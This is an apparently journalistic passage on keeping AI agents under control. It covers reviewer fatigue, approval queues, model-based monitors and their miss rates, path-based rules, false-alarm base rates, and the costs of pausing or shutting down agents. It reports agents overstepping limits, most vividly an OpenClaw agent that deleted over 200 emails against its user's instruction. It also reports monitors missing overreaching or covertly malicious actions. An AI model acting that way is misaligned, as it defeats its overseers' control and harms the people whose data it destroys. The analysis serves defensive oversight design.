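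Less expert reviewers show a similar pattern. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* describes an experiment in which crowdworkers labelled material with and without suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions made them more confident and moved their answers closer to the model's, but did not make them faster. A request for approval should therefore state the facts and leave out the agent's opinion. The prompts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) described each action without recommending approval.

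### Watching an agent work

People who find constant approval tiresome can let the agent run and interrupt when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how often Claude Code users do this. Users with fewer than fifty sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops, whether because it has finished, has a question or the user has interrupted it.)

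Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to watching for problems. That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that require more correction. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the change may simply be users adjusting their settings.

Most interruptions had little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Others stopped the agent because they had enough help to continue alone, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Claude itself classified the reasons, and Anthropic's researchers could not check the underlying conversations by hand because of the company's privacy rules.

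These figures show that people readily steer an agent they are watching, but not how often they watch a harmful action and let it pass. Programming is also unusually easy to supervise, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. A clerk watching an agent issue refunds has no similar way to test whether a customer's product was really broken.

Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, longer than most people could concentrate on a scrolling list of commands. When businesses used Anthropic's models through their own software, people were involved in some way in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

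Replacing live oversight with reading everything afterwards would take a lot of time. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic, in a study of its own staff, estimated that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read what their agents produce.

### Halting Summer Yue's agent

A halt can fail even when the person watching knows a great deal about AI, as it did when Yue lost the emails mentioned earlier. She was using OpenClaw, an agent that ran on her Mac mini and took instructions by text message. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026).

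The agent lost that instruction because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and the harness compresses earlier material when a long task fills that space. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that this happened while the agent was working through Yue's real inbox. Her confirmation step had existed only as a sentence in the agent's instructions. Once that sentence was gone, the agent deleted emails without asking her, and no other control stopped it. Because she had no requests to review, the case is little evidence of how well people review them, but it shows that a person can believe she has the final say when no control gives it to her.

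Yue noticed the problem because the agent's commands were appearing in her chat. Willison (2026) describes screenshots that include a command, labelled a "nuclear option", to bin everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. Yue first replied by asking the agent what was going on. This was a natural question, but it took time, and only the agent that was deleting her emails could answer it.

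She then tried to stop it from her phone, but her messages didn't interrupt the deletions. She ran to the Mac mini and, by her own account in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, stopped the agent only by killing every process on the machine. (ICAEW says she switched the computer off.) By then the agent had deleted more than 200 emails.

She needed a control on her phone that acted directly on the harness or the email account. The retailer's on-call operator will need the same kind of control at home. If a faulty agent pays a £60 refund every ten seconds and the operator takes five minutes to reach a laptop and log in, the retailer will lose £1,800 in that time. Pressing a button is quick, so most of the delay in a manual halt will probably come from noticing the problem, working out what is happening and finding a control that works.

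### How many reviewers does approval need?

Suppose a company runs 200 agents, and each makes three requests an hour that need a person's approval, or 600 requests an hour in total. A reviewer who spends 90 seconds on each can handle 40 an hour, so the company needs 15 reviewers if they are never idle. If they spend 80% of their time on requests and the rest on breaks, handovers and phone calls, it needs 19. Keeping 19 people on duty day and night takes about 80 staff on forty-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness.

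Hiring fewer reviewers doesn't reduce the number of requests. The table shows how long a reviewer can spend on each one without letting the queue grow.

| Reviewers on duty | Seconds per request if never idle | Seconds per request at 80% use |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 114 | 91 |
| 15 | 90 | 72 |
| 10 | 60 | 48 |
| 5 | 30 | 24 |

With five reviewers, each request gets 24 seconds. That might be enough to read a customer's complaint or to look up the order, but probably not both. If the reviewers take 90 seconds instead, they clear only 160 of the 600 requests that arrive each hour, and 3,520 are waiting by the end of an eight-hour shift. A manager who sees that queue will be tempted to ask for faster decisions, which will clear the queue and make the arrangement look from the outside as though it is working.

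More reviewers would give each person more time per request but only partly reduce fatigue. After fifty requests, Anthropic's testers were refusing only about one dangerous command in twenty. Five reviewers would each receive 120 requests an hour and reach fifty in 25 minutes, while 19 reviewers would each take about an hour and a half. Refund reviewers may tire more slowly than coders, but even a fully staffed team would probably need to rotate people or send them fewer requests.

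*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget. It compares a guard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. The second guard's routine requests use up the attention the reviewer needs for a dangerous request, so it is less safe than it sounds.

Waiting for people also slows agents down. In Anthropic's study of its staff, agents spent 80% of their session time waiting for a person to reply. A company in that position will be under constant pressure to approve requests faster or stop requiring approval.

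### The case against a human in the loop

Human approval is often called "human in the loop". Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told The Register in June 2026 that this isn't necessarily the gold standard. He said reviewers start well but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job", an account summarised in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He compares them with a nurse who answers every alarm on her first day in an emergency room but responds less reliably after weeks of false alarms, and eventually someone misses a real emergency.

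Brandwine would instead make a named person responsible for everything an agent does, even when nobody approves the individual steps. Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record which employee it acted for. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, and each agent has a maximum set of permissions. IBM has made a similar argument for human accountability at every stage of development, warning that a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", in which the reviewer takes the blame for a decision they had no real chance to get right.

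Amazon, Google and Microsoft have a commercial interest in criticizing approvals, because they all sell AI services and customers will probably buy more of them if nobody has to approve each step. But the evidence from Anthropic's testers and Citigroup's trader supports Brandwine on repeated approvals. Holding an employee responsible, as he proposes, may make her more careful when she sets up an agent, but it won't stop a bad refund at midnight. His scheme relies on fixed rules and permission limits to do that.

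Defenders of human review reply that people understand context, cope better with novel situations and should settle questions on which reasonable people disagree. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* argues that agents predict without understanding. It cites Amazon as evidence that companies are rediscovering human oversight, saying Amazon added reviews by senior engineers after an AI tool's bad advice contributed to lost orders. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements and says one recent incident involved an AI tool. By its account, a person was already in the loop in that incident, an engineer who followed inaccurate advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki.

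Anthropic's autonomy study gives better support for the point about context. Nearly a third of the interruptions in the study supplied context or corrections that the agent lacked. At the retailer, a clerk may know that fifty complaints about broken kettles are genuine because a delivery van crashed that morning. An automated limit would detect only a suspicious surge in refunds.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers didn't measure this ability, because its planted commands were clearly dangerous in any context. The automated check let 116 of these commands through and the testers caught only six of those, so human review added very little for commands of this kind. There seems to be no comparable experiment on situations new to both the reviewer and the software, so the claim that people handle novelty better rests mostly on general experience.

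Contested judgments are different because they may have no correct answer. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by risk and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where zero is the agreement expected by chance and one is complete agreement. Someone therefore has to decide how much risk the company will accept, and the company can hold a manager to account for that decision in a way that it can't with a program. The disagreement doesn't make any one reviewer more accurate than a machine.

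Both sides can be largely right because they are talking about different decisions. Brandwine's criticism applies to a supervisor approving her hundredth £60 refund of the day, while the reply applies to a manager who decides, perhaps once a month, whether to keep paying refunds during a product recall. A company that uses the manager's case to justify having staff approve routine refunds all day will probably get poor oversight and tired staff.

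### Signs that approval has become a formality

A very high approval rate may mean that people aren't checking requests carefully, but it may also mean that most requests are harmless. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests. This gap shows that the same users can push back when they have something substantial to judge. It doesn't measure how much danger they miss, because users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

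Approval speed is easier to interpret. If a request takes forty seconds to read and the typical approval takes five, reviewers typically aren't reading it in full. The retailer should check decision times at the end of a shift as well as the average, since attention may fall during the shift.

Reviewers who stop taking approval requests seriously also find ways to avoid them. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let certain commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against interpreting repeated approvals as growing trust, because they may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A retailer that finds its supervisors approving refunds in batches should ask them why before concluding that the agent should have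 more freedom.

A reviewer whose written reasons mostly repeat the agent's wording, as many of the analysts' did, may have added nothing. A second reviewer could judge a sample of the same requests from the facts, without seeing the agent's argument. Some disagreement is normal, but if the first reviewer refuses almost nothing and the second refuses one in ten, the first has probably stopped checking.

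The most direct check is to plant a bad request, as Anthropic did. The retailer could ask a supervisor to approve a £600 refund for the £60 kettle, with the gate set to block the payment whatever she answers. It should run the test both early and late in a shift, and tell staff in advance that such tests happen. If supervisors approve most of the planted requests, the retailer should stop counting human approval as a safeguard for that kind of refund.

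## How well automated triggers work

An automated trigger checks the hundredth refund of the day the same way as the first, and it doesn't need a person on watch. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the automated check blocked 89% of them, and that rate stayed flat as sessions got longer. But a trigger responds only to what it measures, so a rule that counts refunds won't stop a single fraudulent refund of £5,000.

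The retailer can choose from four kinds of trigger, and it will probably want some of each.

| Kind of trigger | Example rule for the refund agent | Response | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | No more than 20 refunds in ten minutes | Pause the agent | Cuts off honest customers after a product recall |
| Rule on earlier actions | No refund on an order that already has one | Refuse the refund | Misses a gift card issued in place of the second refund |
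| Monitor that uses a model | The refund must fit the customer's complaint | Hold the refund | Misreads an unusual but genuine complaint |
| Loss of contact | The monitor has not answered for 60 seconds | Pause the agent | A network fault stops a healthy agent |

Fixed limits are the simplest triggers. The retailer can cap the size of each refund, the number in a given period and the daily total, and can restrict which tools the agent may use. The agent can't override these limits, which is also why Citigroup's hard blocks worked. But a limit allows everything below it. Twenty £60 refunds every ten minutes would stay within the rule in the table, but they add up to £7,200 an hour, which a cap on the daily total would catch.

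### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Some harmful acts consist entirely of permitted steps. An agent may need to read customers' records and send emails, but if it reads one customer's record and then emails another customer, it may be leaking personal data. Withdrawing either permission would prevent the leak, but the agent could no longer do its job.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that rules should govern the agent's path, meaning the sequence of steps it has taken so far. Each rule is a function of the agent's identity and registered details, its path, its proposed action, and a shared record of what the company's other agents have done. The output is a number between 0 and 1, which the paper defines as the probability that the proposed action would break the rule.

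An ordinary permission list uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, so it allows or blocks an action regardless of what happened before. An instruction in the agent's prompt isn't a rule under this definition, because it makes some paths less likely but doesn't block any.

A company can't check rules about an agent's path in advance, because the model chooses each step as it goes and two runs of the same task may differ. Of the eight example rules that Kaptein and colleagues give, only three can run before a task starts. They check whether anyone has altered the agent since it was registered, whether its paperwork is complete and whether it is within its permitted hours. The check on hours could still miss a violation, since an agent may start a long task within its hours and keep working after they end. The other five rules need information from the run, such as whether a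 person has approved an external action or how sensitive the data is that the agent has already read.

The shared record matters when the combined actions of two agents break a rule. Suppose the refund agent refunds a customer £60 for her kettle and a separate loyalty agent sends her a £60 gift card for the same complaint. Neither agent's own path contains a double payment, so only a rule that covers both agents can detect it.

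Several rules may apply to the same action. If their outputs are p₁, p₂ and so on, the combined score is

v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Suppose the agent tries to send an email. One rule scores the most sensitive data the agent has read so far. That data is rated 2 on a scale that ends at 4, so the rule outputs 0.5. Another rule scores the length of the run. The agent has taken 30 of its 100 permitted steps, so this rule outputs 0.3. The combined score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.65. The company decides which scores lead to a hold, a request for approval or the end of the task.

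The 0.65 looks more precise than it is. A run that has used 30% of its steps is not 30% likely to have broken a rule, and the formula gives the chance of at least one violation only if the rules fail independently. The paper reports no experiments and lists the calibration of risk as an open problem. For the refund agent, yes-or-no rules would be easier to set and to explain afterwards, and Kaptein and colleagues expect most useful rules to take that form.

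Such rules can run quickly because the software can keep a few running values, such as the number of steps and whether a person has approved the refund, instead of rereading the whole path every time. To prevent an action, the software has to check the rule before the action happens. Some outside suppliers of agents provide only logs, which let a rule report a second refund but not prevent it.

### Monitors that use a model

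A fixed rule for whether a refund fits the customer's complaint is hard to write, so a company may ask a second model to judge. Claude Code's automated check, auto mode, works this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that actions that only read files, and edits inside the user's project, go ahead without a judgement. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one.

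The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reviews the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. Anthropic also removes the results that tools return, since an attacker may have planted instructions in them. As a result, the classifier sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

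Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions: 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions allowed | Data leaks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

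The second stage removed about 95% of the wrongful blocks, but the share of overreaching actions that got through more than doubled, to 17%. That figure represents about nine of 52 actions, a sample small enough to be consistent with a true rate anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude any overreach that nobody noticed.

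In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. A monitor at the retailer could make the same mistake by allowing the agent to refund £600 because a supervisor had written "make it right for her".

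An independent stress test produced much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondary account of the study, describes 128 scenarios that varied in how much an action would affect and how risky its setting was. Auto mode missed 81% of the overreaching actions and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. Some kinds of action bypass its classifier, but the classifier still missed 70.3% of the 160 actions of the kind it does judge. A Claude model, with human verification, decided which actions counted as overreach, and a different judge might have decided differently.

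Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic cases, and Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier. The classifier's miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In another commissioned test, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through planted instructions succeeded. That result is weak evidence about the classifier, because such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average even without it.

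Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference. The August 2026 announcement of these results doesn't include a new rate for wrongful blocks.

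Monitors may do even worse when an agent tries to cause harm covertly. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 caught about half of the malicious behaviour in its tests.

Miss rates for what is nominally one product range from about 6% to 81%, so the retailer can't assume that a supplier's figure applies to refunds. It would need to test the monitor on a few hundred of its own cases, good and bad. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

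### When the monitor stops answering

A crashed monitor raises no alarms, so its failure can look like a night without problems. The retailer therefore needs a trigger that treats silence as a sign of trouble. *AgentTrust* (2026), a program that checks agents' actions before they run, sends an action for review if it can't reach its judging model or if the check crashes. Its developers wrote 13 tests to confirm that such failures never let an action through unnoticed.

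The same idea works for a whole agent. ClawForge's *kill switches for ai assistants* recommends that an agent's software restrict itself when it has received no signal from its control system for too long, though a vendor's blog post is weak evidence. The timer has to run on the agent's side because a stop order can't reach the agent over a broken connection.

If a faulty agent pays a £60 refund every ten seconds, waiting 60 seconds before pausing it costs the retailer up to £360. A five-second wait would cost almost nothing, but it would also stop the agent at every brief network fault. Holding refunds after a few seconds and pausing the agent after a minute would be a reasonable compromise.

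### Four tests for a rule

Some policies make poor triggers. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes four tests for whether software should enforce a rule while an agent is running. The software must be able to observe the event before it happens, the rule must be clear enough to apply, the business must be able to tolerate the intervention, and reviewing the event afterward must be too late to help.

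Koch applies these criteria to a purchasing agent. A rule requiring a person's approval for purchases above €5,000 meets them, because the amount is known beforehand and the rule is precise. A rule that the agent should rank suppliers fairly does not, because fairness requires judgement, so Koch would instead design the ranking carefully, audit it and have people review exceptions. Nobody has yet tested this proposed method in practice, but it is easy to apply to refunds.

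| Proposed rule | Observable beforehand? | Clear? | Tolerable if it fires? | Later review too late? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refund above the price paid | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for large sums |
| No second refund on one order | Yes, with access to earlier payments | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Refund only items that are really broken | No, the agent has only the customer's word | Fairly | No, it would hold most refunds | No |
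| Treat similar customers alike | Only across many refunds | No | Unclear | No, a monthly audit would do |

The third test is harder than it looks, because whether a business can tolerate an intervention depends on how often the trigger fires by mistake.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents take one million actions and ten of them are harmful. A monitor detects 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It catches nine of the ten harmful actions, but it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. Of its roughly 1,009 alarms, less than 1% are real.

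This happens because harm is rare, which statisticians call a low base rate. The next table varies only the false alarm rate, with the same ten harmful actions and 90% detection rate.

| Harmless actions flagged | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | About 4,000 | 9 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.001% | About 10 | 9 | 47% |

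The top row uses the wrongful-block rate that Anthropic published for auto mode. Detecting all harmful actions instead of nine in ten would hardly change any of these shares. For half the alarms to be real, the company would need to cut false alarms to about one in 110,000 harmless actions.

These proportions limit how drastic an automatic response can be. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, there are about 111 false alarms for every real one, so responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if the response prevents more harm in one real case than it causes in 111 false ones. If a hold costs the retailer £2 in staff time and delay, it has to prevent more than £222 of harm in each real case. For a shutdown that costs £500 in lost service, the figure is £55,500. A single alarm from this monitor could therefore justify holding a large refund, but hardly ever shutting down the agent.

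A larger share of a monitor's alarms are real when a company uses it where harm is more common. Suppose all ten harmful actions are among the 10,000 largest refunds. If the monitor checks only those, it still catches nine, but it raises about ten false alarms instead of 1,000, so nearly half its alarms are real. The retailer would then rely on fixed limits for smaller refunds.

Another option is to respond mildly to one alarm and more strongly to several. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent may try something else, but after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software hands over to a person, or ends the process if nobody is available. At a wrongful-block rate of 0.4%, twenty wrongful blocks would take about 5,000 actions on average. Three in a row would be extremely rare if the mistakes were independent, but they probably aren't, because an agent whose legitimate action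 was just blocked may well try a similar one.

OpenAI's monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Axios reports that staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI wants to make shutdown fully automatic for severe cases. Half an hour would be too long for the retailer, because an agent refunding £60 every ten seconds would pay out £10,800 in that time. The retailer should hold the refunds first and investigate afterwards.

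### Offering the agent a safe alternative

Wrongful stops do less harm if the agent can continue the rest of its work. Check Point, a security company, ran an experiment that gave agents a safe alternative when they proposed a dangerous action. According to the Finnish technology site ETN, this prevented attacks about as well as blocking did, and the agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did with no protection.

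This is a vendor's study, and ETN gives no figures. The experiment took place in a research setting and did not measure a commercial product's performance. Check Point also has a product to sell. Its *AI Agent Security Early Access* (2026) describes a detector that flags actions inconsistent with the user's request.

University researchers have reported a result similar to Check Point's but stronger, though it comes from one benchmark. In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) tracked how data moved through an agent's work, checked those movements against written rules and gave the agent specific feedback when it broke one. On AgentDyn, a set of test tasks, no attack succeeded and the agent completed more tasks than it did without any defence.

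At the retailer, the gate might block a second refund, return a message that the order already has one, and suggest sending the customer the payment date or passing her complaint to a clerk. The agent may ignore the suggestion, but it still can't issue the second refund. It then proposes a new action, and the trigger checks that too. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) describes the same loop, with a limit on retries, for agents that operate a computer's screen.

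*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) compared four ways of changing the outcome of 111 runs in which agents had carried out an attacker's instruction, starting each time from the moment before the action. A short written reminder worked best. When the reminder was used in 32 harmless cases, the agent always went on to use a tool, and it used the right one in 94% of them.

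Explaining each refusal is risky because an agent under an attacker's control can use the explanations to find an action that passes. Check Point says that a hijacked agent should be stopped immediately and automatically, and that steering is for the more common agent that pursues its task too eagerly. A trigger often can't distinguish the two, so a low limit on retries is worth having even if it sometimes stops an agent that hasn't been hijacked.

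### Knight Capital's missing limits

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, lost more than $460 million because its software kept sending unintended trading orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in an October 2013 order.

Knight had installed new code on its order-routing system, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the missed server, the setting still switched on that function. The function split a large order into small ones and should have stopped when it had traded enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades, which left the function unable to detect that an order was complete. Knight hadn't retested the function after the move.

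In about 45 minutes, the server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders and about four million trades. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. Its staff didn't know the cause, and in one attempt to fix the problem they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly. Those servers then started the old function too.

Knight had some parts of an automatic stop but hadn't connected them. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding that limit didn't block any orders. A person had to watch the tool that displayed the firm's positions.

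The SEC noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders that left the router with those that had entered it. Even a very loose limit would have triggered within moments, because 212 orders went in and millions came out. This check would have worked without anyone understanding the fault or judging whether any single order looked suspicious.

Limits like this largely avoid the base-rate problem. A company can set one so far above normal activity that it almost never fires by mistake, which makes a strong response, such as stopping everything, practical. The retailer would compare refunds paid with complaints received. If the agent has paid 300 refunds on 40 complaints, the gate should stop all refunds without waiting for anyone to work out why.

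### When the trigger itself is wrong

A trigger's settings can matter as much as its design. *Parallax* (2026) presents another system for checking agents' actions and tests it on 50 ordinary development tasks. The default settings blocked none of them, though with only 50 cases the true rate of wrongful blocks could be as high as about 6%. The maximum-security settings blocked 18. Fourteen of those blocks came from a classifier trained to recognise malicious instructions in text, but used here to judge actions such as writing a file or sending an email. It gave its wrong answers with a confidence of 1.00, so raising the confidence threshold for blocking wouldn't have helped.

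Frequent wrongful stops also lead people to disable the trigger. Check Point warns that users will look for ways around security that interrupts them too readily, and Koch makes the same prediction. The retailer should count how often staff override each trigger and find out why. If staff release nearly every refund that a rule holds, the retailer should change the rule before they stop reviewing the refunds it holds.

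A limit that worked well last year may be wrong now. Suppose the retailer set its limit of twenty refunds in ten minutes when its agent never issued more than eight in that time. If sales triple, the limit will block legitimate refunds at busy times. If the retailer moves most refunds to a second agent, the first agent's limit will be so loose that a fraud could run for hours without reaching it. The rule itself stays the same in both cases, so nobody has a reason to review it.

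Kaptein and colleagues propose that a company re-register an agent whenever it changes the agent's instructions or tools. That would also be a good time to review the agent's limits. The retailer should also review them when sales, prices or the division of work between agents changes, even though the agent itself stays the same.

A trigger that relies on one signal fails when that signal is wrong. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2020 review, the software relied on a single sensor, and false readings triggered the software in both fatal crashes. Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors and stay inactive if they disagreed.

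Some products for stopping agents also depend on a single score. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* reports that a product from Trust3 AI can stop an agent automatically when its security score falls below a threshold, while an administrator has to order CrowdStrike's stop. A customer who switches on the automatic option should find out what goes into the score and how missing data affects it.

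At the retailer, a faulty signal is more likely to cause a missed stop than a wrongful one. If the refund counter reads the payment company's log and the log stops updating, the counter shows no refunds and the limit never triggers a stop. A second count based on the retailer's bank balance would expose the fault. Boeing's solution of doing nothing when the signals disagree suits an aircraft that pilots can fly without the software, but it would leave a faulty refund agent running. The retailer should hold new refunds if either count reaches the limit, but shut down every agent that shares the payment key only if both do.

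## Dividing decisions between people and automated triggers

Suppose an alarm goes off at midnight because the refund agent is paying out unusually fast. The retailer could leave the agent running while the on-call operator investigates, shut it down immediately, or pause it until she has decided. Which of these costs least on average depends on five quantities:

- p, the chance that the alarm is real
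- h, the harm per minute if it is real
- T, the minutes the operator needs to reach a decision
- c, the cost of shutting down a healthy agent
- d, the cost per minute of pausing a healthy agent

If the retailer waits, a real fault does harm for T minutes, so waiting costs phT on average. An immediate shutdown prevents that harm but costs c whenever the alarm is false, an average of (1 − p)c. Automatic shutdown is therefore better than waiting when

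phT > (1 − p)c

An automatic pause also prevents the harm. If the alarm is false, the pause costs d for every minute until the operator releases the agent, an average of (1 − p)dT. Pausing is better than waiting when phT > (1 − p)dT. T appears on both sides and cancels out, which leaves

ph > (1 − p)d

When an operator takes longer to respond, the losses from waiting for her and from wrongly pausing the agent grow in the same proportion. The retailer therefore doesn't need to know how quickly anyone will respond to decide whether a trigger should pause the agent.

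### The cost of a midnight alarm

Suppose that one alarm in twenty is real, and that a real fault causes £2,000 a minute in wrongful refunds, or about 33 refunds of £60 each. The operator needs 12 minutes to respond to an alarm. Shutting down a healthy agent costs £30,000 in abandoned work, lost service and checks before it can restart. Pausing it costs £50 a minute in delayed refunds and staff time.

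| Response | Cost if the alarm is real | Cost if it is false | Average cost per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the operator | £24,000 | Nothing | £1,200 |
| Shut down automatically | Nothing | £30,000 | £28,500 |
| Pause automatically, then review | Nothing | £600 | £570 |

With these figures, pausing is better than waiting if more than 2.4% of alarms are real, and shutdown is better than waiting only if more than 56% are. Even then, a pause would be cheaper than a shutdown unless the operator took more than ten hours to respond, since a ten-hour pause at £50 a minute costs the same £30,000 as a shutdown. Automatic shutdown makes more sense when a pause wouldn't contain the fault, for instance because the agent has launched programs that keep running while it is paused.

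A pause is harder to justify when the fault is slower. If the agent pays one wrongful £60 refund every ten seconds, the harm is £360 a minute, and a pause is worthwhile only if more than 12% of alarms are real. If only 5% are real, the retailer should hold the suspicious refunds and leave the agent running.

The retailer has to estimate p from its own past alarms, and a few dozen won't be enough. If one of its first 20 alarms was real, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 25%, which is too wide a range to decide whether to pause. If 20 of 400 were real, the range narrows to about 3% to 8%, and pausing is worthwhile anywhere in that range.

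### Where the calculation can go wrong

The calculation assumes that a pause takes effect immediately. If it took two minutes, a real fault would cause £4,000 in payouts first, and the average cost of pausing would rise from £570 to £675, still well below the cost of waiting. Even with a delay, pausing costs less on average than waiting, as long as the pause takes effect before the operator would have acted.

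A pause that stops only part of the agent is a bigger problem. If half the wrongful payments come from a second copy that keeps running, the average cost of pausing rises to £1,170, only £30 less than the cost of waiting. A retailer that hasn't tested its pause should probably test it before refining its estimate of p.

Pausing may also lose work. Some agents repeat a step when they resume, so a wrongful pause could leave duplicate refunds to recover. Because this loss is fixed, T no longer cancels out. In this example, pausing is still worthwhile if the fixed loss from each wrongful pause is less than about £660. If the operator needed only three minutes, the limit would be about £165, so a company with fast operators has less reason to pause automatically.

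The weakest assumption is that the operator judges correctly. Suppose she dismisses one real fault in ten as a false alarm, and the fault then continues for another two hours. That adds £1,200 to the average cost of both waiting and pausing, so pausing still costs less. But she is under pressure to restore service while the agent is paused. If that pressure led her to dismiss two real faults in ten while the agent is paused, pausing would cost £2,970 on average, compared with £2,400 for waiting. Anthropic's testers let most of the planted commands through, so errors of this size are plausible, although an operator who receives an alarm at least knows there is something to look for.

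Some actions do all their harm at once, such as a £5,000 refund or an email containing another customer's records. Pausing the agent afterwards is too late, so the trigger has to hold such an action before the harness sends it.

### Which decisions to automate

Automation suits decisions the company can make in advance and stops that are easy to undo. People should decide when the answer depends on context or when a mistake would do serious damage.

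| Decision | Who decides | Reason | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce a fixed limit | Trigger | There is nothing to interpret | Refuse a refund above the price paid |
| Block a known forbidden action | Trigger | The company has already decided | Refuse a payment to a card that didn't pay for the order |
| Respond to a loss of monitoring | Trigger | Nobody can see whether harm is under way | Hold refunds after a few seconds and pause the agent after a minute |
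| Pause one agent | Trigger, followed by a person's review | A mistake is cheap to undo | Pause after twenty refunds in ten minutes |
| Approve an ambiguous action that nobody can undo | Person | The trigger lacks context, and the action can wait | Refund a £600 order when the complaint and the delivery record disagree |
| Shut down many agents | Person, with rare exceptions | A wrongful stop costs a lot | Shut down every agent that shares the payment key |
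| Withdraw credentials permanently | Person | A temporary suspension already stops the harm | Close the agent's account with the payment company |
| Restart | Person | A trigger can detect that a signal has gone but not that the cause has | Return the agent to service after a repair |

As an exception, an automated trigger can order a wide shutdown when a false alarm is very unlikely and a pause might not keep the agent stopped. For example, if both of the retailer's separate refund counts reach the limit, a broken counter is unlikely to be the cause, and waiting 12 minutes for a person could do more harm than the rare mistaken shutdown.

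TechTarget divides the work in much the same way. It recommends "circuit breakers" that automatically stop the malfunctioning part of an agent, pauses that staff can lift, and a manual button for faults that the automatic responses miss. But if a support agent issues refunds outside company policy, TechTarget suggests disabling the agent, revoking its access to tools and halting its current sessions. That response is too drastic for a first alarm in the example above. It also fits poorly with TechTarget's own advice that a small fault, such as unplanned spending, doesn't justify stopping the whole system.

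### AWS's three tiers

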